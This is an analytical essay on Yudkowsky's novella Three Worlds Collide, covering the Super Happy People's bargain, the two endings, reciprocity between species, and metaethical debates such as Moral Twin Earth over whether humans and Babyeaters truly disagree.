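In chapter 5 the Super Happy People's spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, proposes to alter the Babyeaters' life cycle so that the adults eat their children before the children become sentient. The children could still run, scream and make simple spoken objections, but they would not become self-aware until after the hunt. She expects the Babyeaters to refuse and is ready to impose the change by force.

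This proposal is an ingenious answer to the officers' difficulties. It doesn't change the number of births or deaths, so there is no growing population of rescued children to look after. The adults keep the winnowing, so they need not hate themselves for being unable to take part. But they consider the winnowing noble because it means sacrificing children they love, so they may well see killing mindless copies as a fraud.

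The Lady 3rd also offers the Babyeaters compensation, which the humans had never considered. Her species and humanity would both bear extra infants and eat most of them shortly before they became sentient. Humans and Babyeaters would also have to give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Super Happy People would learn to enjoy more complex pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour. Akon remarks that they are offering humanity more than humanity was going to offer the Babyeaters. He says he is inclined to accept, and the Super Happy People destroy the Babyeater ship.

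By then the Engineer has learned from the Babyeaters' data that a ship like theirs can make a star explode, which destroys its starlines. Blowing up the star where the three ships met would keep the Super Happy People away from humanity. The officers had been ready to die for this plan, but they are horrified when Akon points out that it would also keep the Super Happy People away from the Babyeaters, so the winnowing of the children would continue.

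Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", the bargain holds. The Super Happy People deal with the Babyeaters first and then come to Earth, where many people have killed themselves rather than be changed. In the "True Ending", the Confessor admits that Akon is sane but stuns him because Akon would keep his word. The Confessor then takes command and has the crew destroy the star at Huygens, which cuts Earth off and kills fifteen billion people. The route between the Super Happy People and the Babyeaters stays open. The endings therefore differ only in what happens to humanity, since the Super Happy People are free to stop the killing of sentient children in both.

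### Reciprocity

Readers saw the difficulty as soon as the Super Happy People appeared. One reader had already opposed war on the Babyeaters, partly because the next species might be stronger than humanity, and had asked how humans would want that species to treat them. *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved* raises the same problem: if humans may abolish baby-eating, what would stop the Super Happy People from abolishing human pain?

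The argument that a stronger species could treat humans as humans treat the Babyeaters works better as a test of consistency than as a prediction. If humans may change the Babyeaters' bodies, instincts or customs without their consent, they need a reason why a stronger species may not do the same to humans. The argument isn't very convincing as a prediction because the Super Happy People don't wait to see how humans treat the Babyeaters, and sparing the Babyeaters would not have protected humanity.

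Another reader thought the cases differed because many humans are drawn to a life without suffering, while human values don't appeal to the Babyeaters. A third replied that the cases were more alike, because the Babyeaters presumably dislike suffering too but think the winnowing matters more, just as humans dislike suffering but think the right to run their own lives matters more.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a more useful distinction, between objecting to what others do with what is properly theirs and stopping them from violating someone else. He makes it in an essay urging people to be "nicer than Clippy", his name for the paperclip maximizer. A liberal society lets a man fill his garage with paperclips but stops him from torturing his children there. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky made his aliens eat suffering children rather than merely waste resources on something pointless.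 He thinks that humans should mostly leave a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-makers alone, however little humans value paperclips.

On this view, humans may stop the winnowing because the adults are killing others, but the Super Happy People must not abolish the embarrassments and heartbreaks that human adults choose to live with. The view protects humans less where their children are concerned. When Akon says that humans have chosen to keep pain, the Lady 3rd answers that their children haven't, and that the children only call for it to stop. She says her species will answer any child who calls. This takes Mill's exception for children about as far as it can go. Akon himself later wonders why humans only partly numb a screaming ten-year-old's broken finger.

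Human children suffer far less than Babyeater children, who take a month to die in their parents' stomachs, and that affects how much force anyone may use to stop the suffering. But if humans could safely spare their children severe pain and refused, the Super Happy People would have some case for intervening to relieve the children, though not for remaking the whole species or making humans eat infants. One reader suggested that the Super Happy People switch human pain off by default and let people turn it back on when they were old enough to choose. That would answer the Lady 3rd's point about children and leave adults free to live as they do now.

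A limit of this kind would also apply to the humans. They could use force to protect the Babyeater children, but they would have to look for the smallest change to the Babyeaters that would protect them. The Super Happy People's plan for the winnowing may come closer to that than anything the officers thought of, but their plan for humanity goes well beyond the limit.

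## Whether humans and Babyeaters could persuade each other

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the Lady Sensory suggests persuading the Babyeaters to stop eating babies. The Confessor doubts that anyone could, and gently tells her, "I don't believe that's how it works." In chapter 2, the Babyeaters try to persuade the humans to change.

### The Babyeaters' message

The Babyeaters open their two megabytes of text by announcing a "hymn of logic". According to the Lord Programmer, they claim to argue from universal principles and not from instincts that might differ from star to star. So they recognize that humans may not feel as they do, and are looking for premises that any thinking being would have to accept.

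He reads out an example, an argument that humans should bear hundreds of children per couple and eat nearly all of them. According to the argument, Babyeaters bear many children and kill most of them, so they undergo stronger selection and evolve faster than humans, and a species that evolves faster will survive longer. The argument is supposed to convince anyone because evolution and survival are universal.

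Evolution can happen everywhere without everyone wanting more of it. Even the Babyeaters don't seem to treat survival as the point of life. When a reader asked how the Babyeaters could confuse "good" with eating babies if they understood that survival is good, Yudkowsky answered as a Babyeater might: "What good is life without eating babies?"

The Pilot asks whether the Babyeaters have ever bred thousands of children instead of hundreds, to evolve even faster. The Xenopsychologist says their bioengineering could easily manage it, but they haven't done it. If they winnowed for the sake of evolution, they should at least have been tempted. Their evolutionary argument looks like a rationalisation. As the Xenopsychologist points out, they were eating babies for millions of years before they knew about evolution.

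The Lady Sensory offers another test, pointing out that humans in the story already select among millions of sperm and hundreds of eggs, which is stronger selection than the winnowing and kills no children. The Engineer explains that Babyeaters have no sperm or eggs. Instead, two parents intertwine for days and build each child out of crystal. She wonders whether an equivalent is possible for them, since a species that really cared about selection would be glad to hear of one.

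The Pilot's question is less conclusive than it sounds, because extra children bring diminishing returns. If the adults could rank their young on an inherited trait that follows a bell curve, the top 1% would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% about 3.4. Having ten times as many children would therefore strengthen selection by only about a quarter, so a Babyeater could sincerely say that hundreds are enough. The Xenopsychologist advises against suggesting thousands to them, presumably because they might agree. If that is her reason, she suspects the argument could persuade them, but only to kill more children.

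The Babyeaters' other argument is better designed, because it starts from things that humans believe. They argue that eating your children proves sacrifice and loyalty to the tribe, which human authorities praise. They also use old environmentalist arguments for population control and quote Adolf Hitler, not realising that humans consider him evil. The Xenopsychologist explains that the Babyeaters kill and eat any politician who turns out bad, so they assume that a man whom humans put in charge of a country was a leading authority of his age.

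Apart from the blunder about Hitler, nobody at the table answers this argument. The obvious answer is that humans admire people who give up something of their own, and a child's life isn't the parent's to give up. But both species do value sacrifice and loyalty, which gives them at least a starting point for persuading each other.

Akon admits that he had thought of writing a similar message to persuade the Babyeaters that eating babies was not a good thing. The Xenopsychologist thinks the Babyeaters rationalise even more than humans do, but not enough to believe that eating babies is "not a babyeating thing". Akon expects them to have no more success persuading humans.

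The Confessor wants somebody to read the Babyeaters' message because they wrote it honestly and in good will, and because humanity has its own intellectual standards to uphold. Akon can't believe that he is keeping an open mind about eating children, but the Confessor's demand is fair even if Akon isn't. If the officers may dismiss an argument because its conclusion disgusts them, the Babyeaters may dismiss Akon's for the same reason. The Master of Fandom adds that the Babyeaters seem to have worked hard to make the message beautiful. In some parts they even kept the number of light pulses in each unit of argument constant, apparently hoping that the translator would turn it into a human poem.

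### Arguments and the minds that hear them

Yudkowsky had explained the year before why he would expect both messages to fail. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he considers all the minds describable in a trillion bits or less. The claim that they all accept a given argument has two to the trillionth chances to be false.

Yudkowsky then imagines a mind in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a very similar mind with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts. This second mind would reject the same argument. He concludes that compulsion "is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

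Yudkowsky thinks a valid argument can fail to persuade some minds on factual questions as well as moral ones. Someone who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel may put the chance that the next is red at 5/7. Someone else who sees the same draws and follows the same rules of probability, but starts from odder assumptions, can arrive at 2/7. Yudkowsky doesn't infer from this that beliefs about barrels are arbitrary. He says that removing all of a mind's assumptions would leave a rock, not a perfectly neutral judge.

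This shows that for any argument, some possible mind would reject it, but it doesn't show that the Babyeaters would reject this one. The little grey man is there only because somebody put him there, whereas the Babyeaters evolved, use science, and share honour and friendship with humans. One reader thought the Babyeaters had holes in their morality that would disappear with time. Somebody replied that the two species might agree about tolerating reasonable mistakes and still never converge on eating babies. Yudkowsky plainly meant the story that way, but after one day the officers can't be sure that the species would never converge.

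### What a Babyeater means by "good"

Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (August 2008) argues that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and one of them could be wrong about it. He thinks humans arguing about morality usually meet both conditions, because a person's morality is more like an unfinished calculation than a list of opinions.

Yudkowsky's example is Bob, who believes that abortion is wrong. Bob may be mistaken about what a fetus is aware of, or confused about consciousness. His religious upbringing may still sway him even though he no longer thinks it should. Sally can therefore argue with him, and he may turn out to be wrong by his own standards. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to make pencils have nothing like this to argue about, and just do different things. Yudkowsky warned readers not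 to say this about other humans just because they disliked those people's arguments.

In a comment on Roko's LessWrong post *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky says that humans and Babyeaters are discussing two different subjects rather than disagreeing about one, and that the translator is wrong to render both as "morality". With a better translation, the Babyeaters would agree with humans about what is moral, and humans would agree with them about what is "babyeating". Both species would also agree that they find different things compelling. On this view, the Babyeaters are pursuing something other than what is right, rather than making a mistake about what is right.

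Several commenters called this relativism, but Yudkowsky rejects the label. A relativist, as he understands the word, says that if humans wanted to eat babies, it would be right for them to do so. He takes "right" to name a fixed standard, so eating children would still be wrong even if every human were altered to enjoy it. One commenter asked why humans should do what they prefer and not what the Babyeaters prefer. Yudkowsky answered that children shouldn't die, and that they should live, be happy and have fun. He pointed out that this reason doesn't mention humans. In his view, human nature explains why people respond to the reason, but isn't what makes it a good reason.

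That commenter understood the distinction and still thought the view relativist, because Yudkowsky had picked, from all possible standards, the one he found in human brains, and no neutral argument could make a Babyeater care about it. Another said that Yudkowsky used "morality" for what relativists would call the morality that humans have. They are right that much of the dispute is about words, but it still affects what the Lady Sensory can say to the Master of Fandom. On Yudkowsky's view, she can call the winnowing wrong without adding that it is right for Babyeaters, as a relativist of the kind he describes would have to.

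The claim about the translator is harder to defend. "Morality" may be the correct translation of a word that the Babyeaters apply to dreadful things. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, Spaniards who seem to disagree with English speakers about ethics would really be discussing something else. The commenter added that a defender of slavery could likewise accuse abolitionists of merely talking about "abolitionism".

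Yudkowsky's essay suggests that enough facts and reflection might have led slaveholders and abolitionists to agree, but that nothing would persuade the Babyeaters. On this view, however, nobody can translate a Babyeater's word for "good" without first knowing what the whole species would think after perfect reflection, which is more than translators usually need to know.

### Moral Twin Earth

Since 1991, the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons have made a similar objection to the view that moral properties are natural properties. They adapted a thought experiment about a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" is XYZ, a different substance from H₂O. When someone on Earth says water is H₂O and someone on Twin Earth says it isn't, both can be right, because the word means different things on the two planets.

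Moral Twin Earth is an imagined society very like ours, except that something different guides its use of moral words. Horgan and Timmons use it to argue against a kind of theory that the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) illustrates with an example, on which "right" refers to whatever property regulates people's praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximising happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth it is keeping certain rules. The theory then implies that the two societies do not contradict each other when one calls an act right and the other calls it wrong. Horgan and Timmons think the societies obviously disagree, and Levy's summary in *Moore on Twin Earth* makes clear that their case rests on this intuition.

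Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, call a theory "chauvinistic" if it ties a word's meaning so tightly to one group's usage that real contradictions vanish. They were criticising philosophers such as Richard Boyd and David Brink, but the criticism also fits Yudkowsky's remark about the translator. The Babyeaters' own message supports this criticism. If "good" means only "babyeating", they have written two megabytes to show that eating babies is babyeating, which no human denies, but they evidently want humans to start eating babies too.

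Yudkowsky could reply that the species do conflict, but over what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that some philosophers treat moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, such as desires that can't both be satisfied. Relativists can borrow this account even if they think both sides are saying something true. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) proposes something similar for naturalists, who can say that ordinary moral judgements describe natural facts but that the last "ought" before action expresses an attitude. The Lady Sensory and the Babyeaters then clash over what should happen to the children, whatever their words refer to.

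That explains the conflict, but perhaps not the whole intuition. Two passengers who both want the last seat on a train have incompatible desires, but they needn't disagree about anything. Most people who condemn the winnowing think the Babyeaters are mistaken about something, not merely that their desires conflict with human ones.

*Return to Moral Twin Earth* also argues that Horgan and Timmons's example loses its force when described in full. The novella describes its aliens at some length, and its readers still disagree about whether the Babyeaters are mistaken or only different. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the Moral Twin Earth objection makes any naturalist theory it applies to hopeless. Elliott and Isserow, however, argue that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for analytic naturalism, which holds that moral terms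 can be defined in natural terms.

### Whether the Babyeaters are simply wrong

In a comment on Peter Watts's *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, DB Ellis argued that the Babyeaters' views are "simply wrong". Ellis holds an ideal-observer theory, on which the correct moral judgement is the one someone would make if they understood everyone's experience from the inside and favoured nobody. Ellis wrote that the Babyeaters fail this test because they can't be objective about the winnowing and rationalise it heavily.

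Watts distrusted the comparison of mild with extreme suffering that Ellis relied on. He argued that how much someone suffers depends on what they are used to, since two bowls of rice a day would be a windfall to a starving man in Malawi but a hardship to Bill Gates. He thought Ellis was making human expectations the standard for everyone, which he said has rarely ended well. Ellis answered that the standard was the sufferer's own experience, not the observer's revulsion, and that it must include the children's experience, since children are 99% of the species.

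Ellis has the stronger argument here. A child who takes a month to die inside its parent is suffering by its own standard, and Watts's example gives no reason to ignore that suffering. It is less clear that bias explains what the adults do. Ellis suggested that the Super Happy People might make them feel the children's agony directly, though even that might not be enough. Since the adults admire the winnowing for being hard, feeling more of the pain might only convince them that the sacrifice was greater. To stop, they would also have to think that a child's suffering matters as much as the tribe's tradition, which is part of what they reject.

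The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a moral disagreement radical if it would persist under ideal conditions, with no ignorance or bias to explain it. Yudkowsky designed the Babyeaters' disagreement with humans to be radical, but Ellis thinks it isn't. Even if Yudkowsky is right, Ellis could still call the Babyeaters wrong, because a judgement can be correct without persuading everyone. But Ellis would have to give up the hope that better information would change their minds.

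The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected to a later version of Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky had argued that no change to the physical world could make it right to slaughter babies, so rightness must be a matter of logic "all the way down". Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed that moral reasoning is a kind of applied logic, but pointed out that logic needs axioms. He thought the axioms of morality come from the biology of conscious social animals like humans.

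A commenter replied that the two men disagreed less than Pigliucci supposed, because Yudkowsky could say that biology explains why humans care about morality. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, who draws the same distinction in his remarks about the Babyeaters. But Pigliucci's point raises a problem for both men when two social species have different biologies. If biology supplies the axioms, the Babyeaters' nature would seem to supply theirs, and Pigliucci would need a further reason to prefer the human ones. If biology only explains why each species cares about its own axioms, Yudkowsky still has to explain why one set should be called "morality".

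### Whether the two sides understand each other

In *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, Ladischenski suggests that humans and Babyeaters may not know what they are arguing about, although the whole dispute assumes that they do. Two sides that are too confident they understand each other can appear to have a real conflict of values. His paraphrase test is meant to detect this before any negotiation. If the humans paraphrased the Babyeaters' position and the Babyeaters answered that they had missed the point, the officers would know that their plans rested on a misunderstanding.

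He wants accuracy, and he also wants each side to know that the other has understood. Similarly, two generals who separately learn where the enemy is can't coordinate an attack until each knows that the other knows.

One commenter called this a refusal to engage with the story, like asking whether the trolley in the trolley problem has brakes. The commenter added that the same doubt would apply to any two minds that ever talked. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky, who is entitled to stipulate that the values conflict. But the officers deciding whether to start a war don't know that they are in a thought experiment, so it doesn't help them much.

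A reader under Watts's post went further and refused to believe that the crew could have analysed an alien database correctly. The reader suggested that pain might mean something else to crystal creatures, or that the children might expect to go straight to heaven. Ellis replied that the humans had both the archive and the Babyeaters' own treatise as evidence.

The treatise is a partial check on the Xenopsychologist's description of a species that prizes sacrifice and loyalty to the tribe, since the Babyeaters appeal to both in their own words. It also shows how they understand humans, which is half of Ladischenski's test. They recognize that humans don't eat their children and that humans admire sacrifice, but they misjudge Hitler. The same program translated the archive and the treatise, however, so the same error could affect both.

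The quotations from human authorities could help test the translation program, though nobody in the story thinks of this. They have gone from English into Babyeater and back, and the Lord Programmer has to write another program to recover the originals. Comparing the originals with what came back would give him a rough measure of how much the translator garbles. The comparison would not reveal a word that the translator gets wrong in the same way in both directions, and on Yudkowsky's view "morality" is such a word.

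To find out, the officers would have to ask the Babyeaters whether they would still call the winnowing good if it might slow their evolution and shorten their time in the universe. If they said yes, survival was never their reason for it, but if they said no, the humans would have something to argue with them about. The third ship arrives before anyone has drafted a reply.
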